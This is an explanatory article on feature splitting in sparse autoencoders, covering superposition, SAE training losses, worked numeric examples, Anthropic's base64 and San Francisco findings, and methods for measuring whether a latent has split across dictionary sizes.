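# Feature splitting: how a sparse autoencoder's features divide as its dictionary grows

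## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does its dictionary size decide?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each piece of that activity with a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which researchers hope will be easier to interpret than the raw activity. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and that number affects what the latents represent. Feature splitting occurs when one broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger dictionary for the same model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed this in a very small language model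 and named it in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. This list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model on which researchers have tested many sparse autoencoders, the activation that passes from layer to layer has 768 numbers.

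A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents: that the text is in Korean, say, or that a quotation has just ended. The working assumption behind SAEs is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. When the feature is present, the activation contains an arrow along that direction, and the arrow's length gives the feature's strength. When several features are present, their arrows add. (Anthropic's papers also use "feature" for a latent. The two are worth keeping apart, since whether latents match the model's features is much of what people disagree about.)

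A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model may well use many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

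This is called superposition. A network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. If features are rare, though, two neighbours seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step in the network can filter out the faint readings. Superposition also works far better in high-dimensional spaces than in the pentagon example, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of the same kind of toy model, explains that the vectors of the represented features can all be perpendicular until the features outnumber the dimensions, when some have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to a full-sized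 language model.

Superposition would explain why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation in a layer where the network applies its nonlinear step to each coordinate separately. If there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so one neuron takes part in many features and fires on a mixture of inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

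The link between superposition and polysemanticity is only a hypothesis, and the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly distinguishes the two. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that fires ambiguously on two features can improve the model's predictions more than one that fires cleanly on a single feature. Researchers have more recently questioned how hard neurons are to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are enough to control whether it picks a singular or a plural verb. On that task, neurons give about as compact a description as SAE latents. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire went further in an essay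 of 15 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, whereas his 2023 attempt made sense of 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it.

If neurons are as useful for interpreting models as some researchers think, there is less need for SAEs, and anyone troubled by splitting can study neurons instead. Arora and colleagues give splitting as one of their reasons for preferring neurons. But SAEs remain in wide use, and their latents split regardless of how useful neurons prove to be.

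### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to find the overlapping directions and to read off, for each activation, which few of them are present. Its first half is the encoder. The encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and returns $m$ numbers, one for each latent:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights with one row per latent, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one learned offset per latent. To score a latent, the encoder multiplies each number in its row by the matching number in $x$, adds up the products and adds the offset. ReLU then turns every negative score into zero. The result for latent $i$ is its activation value $f_i$. The latent fires if $f_i$ is above zero, and a larger $f_i$ means it fires more strongly.

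The decoder goes back the other way and builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Here $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. When the latent fires, it adds $d_i$, scaled by $f_i$, to the reconstruction. Each latent therefore has a row of encoder weights that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that determines what it contributes.

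The usual way to compare two decoder directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The dot stands for the sum of products just described, and $\|d\|$ is the length of $d$. The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A high value suggests that two latents have related meanings, since they push the reconstruction in nearly the same direction.

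Training adjusts the weights and directions so as to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible on average over a very large sample of activations (eight billion of them for Bricken and colleagues). In the classic version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, here an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all activation values times $\lambda$, a number the researcher sets. The loss has no term for meaning, and no human specifies which features the SAE should learn.

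With more latents than dimensions and no penalty, an SAE could rebuild $x$ in infinitely many ways, most of them with a large part of the dictionary firing at once. The L1 penalty grows with the total activity of the latents, so it drives most values to zero. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of latents that fire, whose average over inputs is L0, but a count changes in whole steps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. L1 is an imperfect substitute. Halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of the directions, as do Bricken and colleagues. Shrinkage is harder to remove, because L1 penalizes size and so also pulls the values of latents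 that should fire below what the best reconstruction needs.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their encoder uses an older rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. This avoids the shrinkage a penalty causes, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$ instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach the desired sparsity. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopts TopK for this reason. The drawback is that $k$ is fixed, so a comma gets the same number of latents as a dense technical phrase.

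### A worked example

Suppose an activation has three numbers, $x = (3, 4, 2)$, and the dictionary has five latents. All offsets are zero, and all five decoder directions have length one. Each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction, a simplification that Cunningham and colleagues used.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Score on (3, 4, 2) | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
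| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −1, 0) | −4 | 0 |

The score of latent 1, for instance, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 5. Two latents fire, and the decoder multiplies each one's direction by its activation and adds the results, which reconstructs the input exactly: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The directions of latents 1 and 2 are perpendicular, but five directions in three dimensions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Latents 1 and 5, for example, have a cosine similarity of −0.8.

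With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.4$, the exact reconstruction has no error and a penalty of 0.4 × 7, for a loss of 2.80. If training lowers the two latent values to 4.8 and 1.8, the reconstruction becomes (2.88, 3.84, 1.8), with a squared error of 0.08. But the penalty falls to 2.64, so the total loss falls to 2.72. This is called shrinkage: the L1 penalty favors smaller latent values even though they make the reconstruction less accurate. A TopK rule with $k = 2$ would have kept the values at 5 and 2. With $k = 1$, it would have kept only latent 1 and returned (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4.

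A bigger dictionary can also reduce the error. We can add a sixth latent with roughly the activation's direction, (0.56, 0.74, 0.37). With a value of about 5.4, it can rebuild (3, 4, 2) on its own, so even $k = 1$ gives almost no error. The drawback is that the dictionary needs an extra, rather specialised latent.

### How many latents exist, and how many fire

Dictionary size, also called width, is the total number of latents in the autoencoder. L0 is the average number that fire on an input. A researcher can change either one while barely changing the other, though they are easy to confuse because both count latents.

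Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty. The smallest had 768 latents and the largest 98,304, or 128 times as many. L0 rose only from 35 to 44 across that range, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. On a given token, about one latent in 22 fires in the smallest dictionary and about one in 2,200 in the largest, so the average latent in the largest fires about a hundredth as often. This follows from the counts alone, whatever the latents mean, so it doesn't tell us whether the extra latents divide up what the small dictionary already covered or capture things it missed.

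A fair comparison between dictionary sizes has to hold sparsity roughly steady. If someone enlarges the dictionary and lowers L0 at the same time, they will find different latents but won't know which change caused the difference.

An SAE's nominal size can exceed the number of latents it uses, because some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, but with them only 7% died in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

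Reconstruction error alone can't determine how large a dictionary should be. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally scored better, both on reconstruction error and on most of their other measures of quality. But they also point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could hold one latent for every possible activation, which would reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining any of it.

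### How a latent gets its label

Training gives each latent an index number but no name. To label a latent, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the pattern in passages on which a latent fired. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. A label is a guess from a sample, and it can be too broad and still score well. Gao and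 colleagues recall a case in which "stop" passed as the label for something that fired only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

Suppose a researcher has labelled a latent "legal text", and that in a larger dictionary several latents divide the same passages among them, one firing on case citations and another on contract clauses. The original is the coarse latent, and those that replace it are the fine latents. How are the coarse and fine latents related, in their directions and in when they fire? Does "legal text" still describe anything in the larger dictionary, or was it only ever true of the smaller one?

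## What did Anthropic see when it enlarged the dictionary?

The idea of feature splitting and most of the examples still used to explain it come from two Anthropic studies. The first, from October 2023, is about a language model far too weak for practical use. The second, from May 2024, is about Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. In each study, researchers trained SAEs of several sizes on one model and compared what the latents responded to.

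### A one-layer model and its dictionaries

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer, in which an attention block moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons then processes each token separately. They trained this model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained their SAEs on the activations of the 512 neurons.

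In a one-layer model, no later layers stand between the MLP and the output, so a latent's decoder direction affects the model's next-token prediction almost directly. Multiplying this direction by the model's output weights gives each token in the vocabulary a logit weight, which measures how much that token's chances rise or fall when the latent fires. Researchers can therefore describe a latent both by the text on which it fires and by the tokens it makes more likely. SAE training uses only the activations, not the model's predictions, so the second description is a useful check on the first.

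The smallest dictionary, A/0, has 512 latents, one per neuron. A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384, and the largest, A/5, has 131,072. In the paper's notation, A is the model and the number after it is the training run, so A/1/2357 is latent 2357 in run A/1. The researchers kept the penalty's strength, λ, fixed throughout the series, though that doesn't guarantee a fixed L0.

Larger dictionaries captured more of what the MLP does. When the researchers replaced the real activations with A/1's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and with A/5's it kept 94.5%. As the dictionary grew, they also kept finding latents that fired more rarely, so they concluded that they hadn't found all the features of even this tiny model.

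### Base64: from one latent to three

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an image, as text that looks like gibberish. It uses 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, and the signs + and /. A/0 has only one latent related to base64, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string.

A/1 has three base64 latents, which together seem to cover what A/0/45 covered. The researchers began with the most active, A/1/2357, which fired on base64 text but not on every base64 token. Closer inspection showed that it fires mainly on letters, while A/1/2364 fires mainly on digits.

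The logit weights show why digits need a latent of their own. Both latents favour largely the same next tokens, but A/1/2364 favours digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it would cut the string Bq89mp into Bq, 89 and mp, not Bq, 8, 9 and mp. If the current token is a single digit, the next token can't be another digit, even in a random string. The model uses this pattern, and a single latent for all of base64 can't represent the difference.

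The third latent, A/1/1544, was hard to interpret because the passages on which it fired had no obvious pattern. The first clue was its strong response to the token ICAgICAg. Four base64 characters encode three bytes, and these eight characters encode six spaces in a row. This suggested that the latent might fire on base64 that encodes ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation.

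To check this, the researchers decoded the passages on which each of the three latents fired most strongly. Decoding only works on complete groups of four characters, and a passage may start in the middle of a group, so they searched each passage for the stretch that gave the most printable characters. Only the top passages for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decode to ASCII text.

The label "base64 that encodes ASCII" may not fully describe the latent, because the test used only the strongest examples and the latent may do something else when it fires weakly. The researchers hadn't been looking for kinds of base64, and they were pleased that the SAE found a distinction nobody would have thought to test for. There is also some evidence that the letter latent, A/1/2357, isn't a fluke of one training run. The team trained a second model, B, which differs from A only in its random starting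 point, and B's SAE of the same size has a latent whose firing correlates at 0.85 with that of A/1/2357.

Latents for other scripts are split in a similar way. A/1 has several for Arabic. When the tokenizer breaks an Arabic character into two tokens, A/1/3399 fires on the first and A/1/3450 on the second. In a random sample of text, A/1/3450 missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent, A/1/3134, fired on exactly those five.

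A/2 has many more than three base64 latents. It may seem odd that A/1 has no general base64 latent alongside its three narrower ones, since a person enlarging a dictionary would keep the broad entry and add the narrow ones beneath it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses whether this example is evidence that networks don't encode hierarchies, and concludes that dictionary learning would split a hierarchy even if the network did encode one.

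### "The" in mathematics

Many latents in the one-layer model respond to a particular token in a particular context. One of them, A/0/341, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, but also on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase is about to follow, so "a mathematical noun phrase comes next" might be a better label than "the". A/2, which has 32 times as many latents as A/0, has narrower versions for separate subject areas.

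| Latent | Dictionary size | Context | Words it makes likelier after "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | 512 | Mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

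The last column matters most because it shows that the model's activations differ by subject. An SAE with spare latents could in principle divide mathematical text into groups that don't reflect any difference in the activations, but the narrow latents would then have nearly the same decoder directions and favour the same words. Instead, they favour different words. This doesn't show whether the model has a separate feature for "the" in algebra, or one feature for "the" and another for algebra that are present together.

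The larger runs also separate "the" from "a", since slightly different noun phrases follow the two articles.

To see which latents came from which, Bricken and colleagues drew lines between latents in different runs that fired on similar tokens. Latents merged as well as split as the dictionary grew, so the lines didn't form a simple tree with each coarse latent branching into finer ones. For example, if a small dictionary has one latent for mathematical prose and another for computer code, a larger dictionary's latent for "the" in machine learning might take some of its cases from each. Latents still generally became more specific, but it isn't always possible to say which coarse latent a fine one replaced, or how many fine latents replaced a coarse one.

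### Single-token latents and the many versions of "the"

Some latents in the small dictionaries looked like mistakes. Each fired strongly on a single token, apparently on every occurrence of it. One fired on " P", a space and a capital P, which begins words such as "Pattern" when the tokenizer breaks them up. It would be strange for the model to use MLP neurons just to register the presence of " P", because it can learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without the MLP.

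Bricken and colleagues attribute the oddity to feature splitting. They propose that the model has many features for " P" rather than one, each with its own context and effect on the prediction, and that a small dictionary lumps them together. The larger dictionaries contain a variety of " P" latents that fire in different contexts and make different continuations more likely. But the researchers found these by hand rather than with the similarity measure they used for the mathematical latents, so this case depends more on their judgement.

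If they're right, a coarse latent can mislead even when its label is accurate. "Fires on every ' P'" correctly describes the latent in the small dictionary, but it suggests a feature that the model doesn't have.

The word "the" is a more extreme case, with over a hundred latents in run A/4 that respond primarily to it in one context or another. Some distinctions of this kind are easy to justify. A model needs to treat "die" differently in German, where it is an article, than in English, where it is a verb or noun. Separate latents for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics are harder to explain, and the researchers had not expected them. In small dictionaries, the corresponding latents often represent only a token or only a context. Latents that combine the two become common as the dictionary grows.

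Some latents in the largest runs are so specific that they amount to memorized text. In A/4, a series of latents fires one after another through part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", legal language found at the top of many open-source software files. Each latent makes the next words more likely. The team saw such latents only in runs with relatively large dictionaries.

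Although latents kept getting narrower, the researchers were not very worried about which dictionary size to choose. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would recover and smaller dictionaries summarize. Someone studying a large model could start with a small dictionary to find the broad categories, then use a larger one for the details, as the team had done with base64.

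### San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers have since found splitting beyond the one-layer model, including in GPT-2 small, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey. The best-known example in a large model comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the activations that pass between layers about halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the same penalty strength for all three. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and each SAE accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

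Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The table gives the approximate number of live latents and the study's count of San Francisco latents.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

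The number of San Francisco latents grew by a factor of 11, about as much as the number of live latents, so San Francisco's share of the live latents hardly changed. The full dictionary grew by a factor of 32. The steady share could easily be a coincidence. Base64 went from one latent to three while the one-layer model's dictionary grew eightfold, so there's no reason to expect every topic to keep its share.

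The evidence for a split is also different here. Templeton and colleagues count latents as products of a split if their decoder directions are close to the original's and they represent related but more specific concepts. They don't report whether the eleven latents together fire on the same text as the original did. The earlier study at least made that comparison for base64. Some of the eleven latents near San Francisco could divide up the original's cases, while others could represent things the original never responded to.

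This part of the dictionary is clearest around a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the largest SAE. Its nearest neighbours include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Further away are Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, and further still are tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye. Anthropic's summary for general readers also lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. Nearby latents are therefore related in several ways. Alcatraz is a place in San Francisco, while *Vertigo* is a film set there, so a researcher studying what "San Francisco" split into has to decide whether to count both.

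Nearly all of the bridge latent's strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the SAE on text alone. When the latent fires weakly, it also responds to other landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That is good evidence that the latent's direction has to do with the bridge, though the latent doesn't reach this strength in ordinary use.

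The smallest dictionary also has latents that cover the bridge. One fires on popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Another fires on transport infrastructure, such as bridges, tunnels and ferries. The study doesn't trace the specific latent back to either, and it would be hard to choose because the bridge is both a tourist attraction and infrastructure, as well as part of San Francisco.

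Some latents in the larger dictionaries have no counterpart in the smaller ones. The 4-million and 34-million SAEs have a group of earthquake latents near the bridge latent. The corresponding area of the 1-million SAE has nothing similar, and even the nearest latents don't seem related to earthquakes. Some of the latents added in a bigger dictionary therefore represent things the smaller one left out, rather than finer divisions of what it already represented.

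### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts get a latent. They gave Claude a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model write a description of each. A human rater then decided whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. A description that mentioned Feynman by name was just specific enough to count, while one about mid-20th-century physicists was too broad.

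Even the largest dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The researchers thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than a full set would contain.

Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Chemical elements, for example, form a fixed list, and some are mentioned much more than others. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not. The researchers found the same pattern for cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using between 100 and 200 concepts in each category. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

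Anthropic roughly estimated that a concept has an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That frequency is a little less than one occurrence per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and a little less than one per 12 million for the largest. A concept that occurs once in five million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the third dictionary but not in the first two. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

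This gives a simple account of when narrow latents appear. As the dictionary grows, the threshold drops, and rarer concepts that used to share a broad latent can get their own. The account doesn't explain why the broad latent should disappear when the narrow ones appear. The frequencies are also approximate, because the researchers counted a name wherever it appeared as a separate word. The count for the element lead, for example, includes the verb "to lead". The researchers also couldn't tell whether a concept must be common in the SAE's training data or in Claude's to get its own latent, since they trained the SAEs on text much like the text Claude had learned from.

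A reconstruction can preserve information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify the concept together. If a dictionary had one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, the two would be enough to identify New York City. A larger dictionary might give the city its own latent, which would then take over cases from both.

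## How can one tell that a latent has split?

Researchers infer that a latent has split from similarities between the trained latents of a small dictionary and a large one. They train the two dictionaries separately, so no latent in the large dictionary actually develops from one in the small dictionary. They can measure similarity in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

### What a clean split would look like

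Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a split in terms of sets. Treat each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. Let $\theta$ be the coarse latent's set, and let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ be the sets of the fine latents. The coarse latent has split if

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \;\text{ for } j \neq l$$

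The fine latents together fire on the same inputs as the coarse latent did, and two of them rarely fire on the same input.

Suppose the "legal text" latent fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample. In a larger dictionary, a latent for case citations fires on 500 tokens and a latent for contract clauses on 450, with 10 tokens in common. Together they fire on 940 tokens, and 920 of those are among the original 1,000. The F1 score, which Zhang and colleagues use to compare latents with human concepts, can measure how closely this pair matches the original latent. It is twice the number of tokens shared by the pair and the original, divided by the sum of their totals. Here that is 2 × 920 / (1,000 + 940), or about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

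Zhang and colleagues don't specify how close the match has to be. They also point out that separately trained dictionaries need not be nested, so a fine latent can take some of its cases from outside the coarse latent, as in Anthropic's one-layer model.

The condition that fine latents rarely overlap is weak evidence on its own, because training for sparsity discourages overlap and two latents picked at random from a large dictionary will seldom fire together. The first condition is more demanding, but to check it a researcher has to know which fine latents to include, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents has too many combinations to try them all. A researcher who can choose any latents might also build a good match from narrow ones that are barely related. In practice, researchers need a measure that takes less computation to pick candidates.

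### Comparing directions and firing patterns

The easiest measure to compute is the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which requires only the two trained dictionaries and no text. Leask and colleagues prefer it for that reason, and because the decoder direction captures how a latent affects the reconstruction. They compared it with the similarity of the latents' activation values for their GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variation in the other.

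However, that agreement holds only for fairly similar pairs. A decoder direction also gives no information about when a latent fires, because that depends on the encoder. If a fine latent carries enough specific information, its direction can differ a lot from the coarse latent's, so a cosine threshold can miss a real split.

The alternative is to run the same text through both SAEs and correlate the latents' activation values. This works even between two different language models, whose activation spaces have no common axes. Bricken and colleagues used it to match their base64 letter latent with one from a separately trained model.

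A plain comparison of activation values works less well for splits, though, because the more fine latents a coarse latent splits into, the less any one of them resembles it, even if the split is perfect. Suppose $r$ fine latents evenly divide the cases on which a coarse latent fires, and every latent fires equally strongly on all its cases. The cosine similarity between the coarse latent's activation values and those of any one fine latent is then $1/\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.71 for two fine latents, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten.

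Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by using a masked cosine similarity. They compared activation values only on tokens where one of the two latents fires, and drew a line connecting any two latents that scored above roughly 0.4. If the comparison uses only the fine latent's tokens, each fine latent in the example scores 1, however many there are.

Masked similarity has the drawback that a very broad latent will score well with almost any fine latent. If a latent fires at constant strength on a share $p$ of the fine latent's tokens, the masked similarity is $\sqrt{p}$, so it can reach a threshold of 0.4 by firing on only 16% of those tokens.

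Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they looked for broad and narrow latents within single dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each latent, they found the rarest other latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. When that broader latent was fairly specific, firing on under 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs passed a test of whether one concept was a kind of the other. Latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, came under one for news media. But for 87% of the narrow latents, the broader latent wasn't that specific. The researchers also found apparent nesting, where one latent's cases fall inside another's, in artificial data that had only overlapping clusters and no broader or narrower concepts. So nesting alone isn't good evidence that two latents are related in meaning.

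### Testing with a known concept

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) counted how many latents it takes to detect the first letter of a word, which has a known correct answer. They used Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

Their test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property. A k-sparse probe can use only $k$ latents. To choose them, the researchers train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights. They raise $k$ from 1 to 15 and record the F1 score each time. A second latent should add little if one latent detects "starts with L" on its own, but if two latents share the concept, the score should jump when the probe can use both.

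This happened for L in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the model's first layer. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", such as the "li" at the end of "Søli", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital "L". The score for N, by contrast, hardly changed as the researchers added latents. Chanin and colleagues saw rises of 0.05 to 0.1 in clear cases, so they count a rise of more than 0.03 as a split. By this measure, sparser SAEs split the letters more often.

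A threshold of 0.03 is easy to reach. If a latent never fires wrongly but catches only 94% of the cases, its F1 score is 0.97. A second latent that catches the remaining 6% would raise the score to 1 and count as a split, even though it covers only a few exceptions.

This test also doesn't use a smaller dictionary, since both L latents come from the same SAE. It shows that several latents share a concept that people would treat as one, but not that a smaller dictionary had a single latent for it. The test needs labelled examples, so it couldn't have found an unexpected category such as base64 that encodes ASCII.

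### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues developed a method that directly compares dictionaries of different sizes. They add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 small dictionaries and, for Gemma 2 2B, to two Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

In the earlier example, latent 1 alone rebuilt the activation (3, 4, 2) as (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4. Suppose the small dictionary contains only that latent. If we add a latent with direction (0, 0, 1) and a value of 2, the error falls to zero, because the new latent supplies the missing third component. If we instead add a near-copy of latent 1, the reconstruction becomes roughly (6, 8, 0) and the error rises to about 29, because both latents add nearly the same vector.

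Leask and colleagues call a latent a "novel latent" if it lowers the error and a "reconstruction latent" if it raises the error. A reconstruction latent can be useful only if it replaces the latents it overlaps with.

Testing every combination of latents this way would take too much computing, so decoder similarity serves as a substitute. Each latent in the larger dictionary is scored by its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2, adding latents that scored below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and adding those above 0.7 tended to raise it. For Gemma 2 2B, the change came at about 0.4. The threshold therefore doesn't carry over between models, and using GPT-2's for Gemma would classify many redundant latents as novel.

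The most detailed results are for the two smallest dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 have no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these 657 fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. If the smaller dictionary lacks what this latent captures, it should do especially badly on text where the latent fires.

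| Dictionary | Error where the "make sure" latent is silent | Error where it fires | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both dictionaries have higher error on "make sure", but the increase is twice as large for the one without the latent. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 latents. When they added them all to the smaller dictionary, its error fell by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two dictionaries. Like the earthquake latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents represent things the smaller dictionary missed.

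The 657 novel latents make up 43% of the larger dictionary. In their 2025 paper on Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues attribute a figure of about one third to the same work. That can't be the share for this pair at a threshold of 0.7, but it could be right for other pairs or as an average over several. The share depends on which dictionaries are compared and on the threshold, since lowering the threshold moves latents from the novel group into the reconstruction group. Neither figure is a general rule for how much of a larger dictionary is new.

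The other 879 latents are reconstruction latents. To replace old latents with them, the researchers have to know which old and new latents go together. They draw a graph with the smaller dictionary's latents on one side and the larger dictionary's on the other, and connect any two whose decoder similarity is above the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a unit. If a group has one latent on each side, the latent has barely changed between the dictionaries. If it has one latent from the smaller dictionary and two from the larger, it looks like a split.

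In some groups, several latents from the smaller dictionary connect to the same latent in the larger one. Leask and colleagues interpret these as compositions, such as "blue" and "square" combining into "blue square", and test that idea further by training SAEs on the decoder directions. Such groups form easily because a direction exactly halfway between two perpendicular ones has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just enough to connect it to both. Two otherwise unrelated latents can therefore end up in the same group because both connect to the same latent in the larger dictionary.

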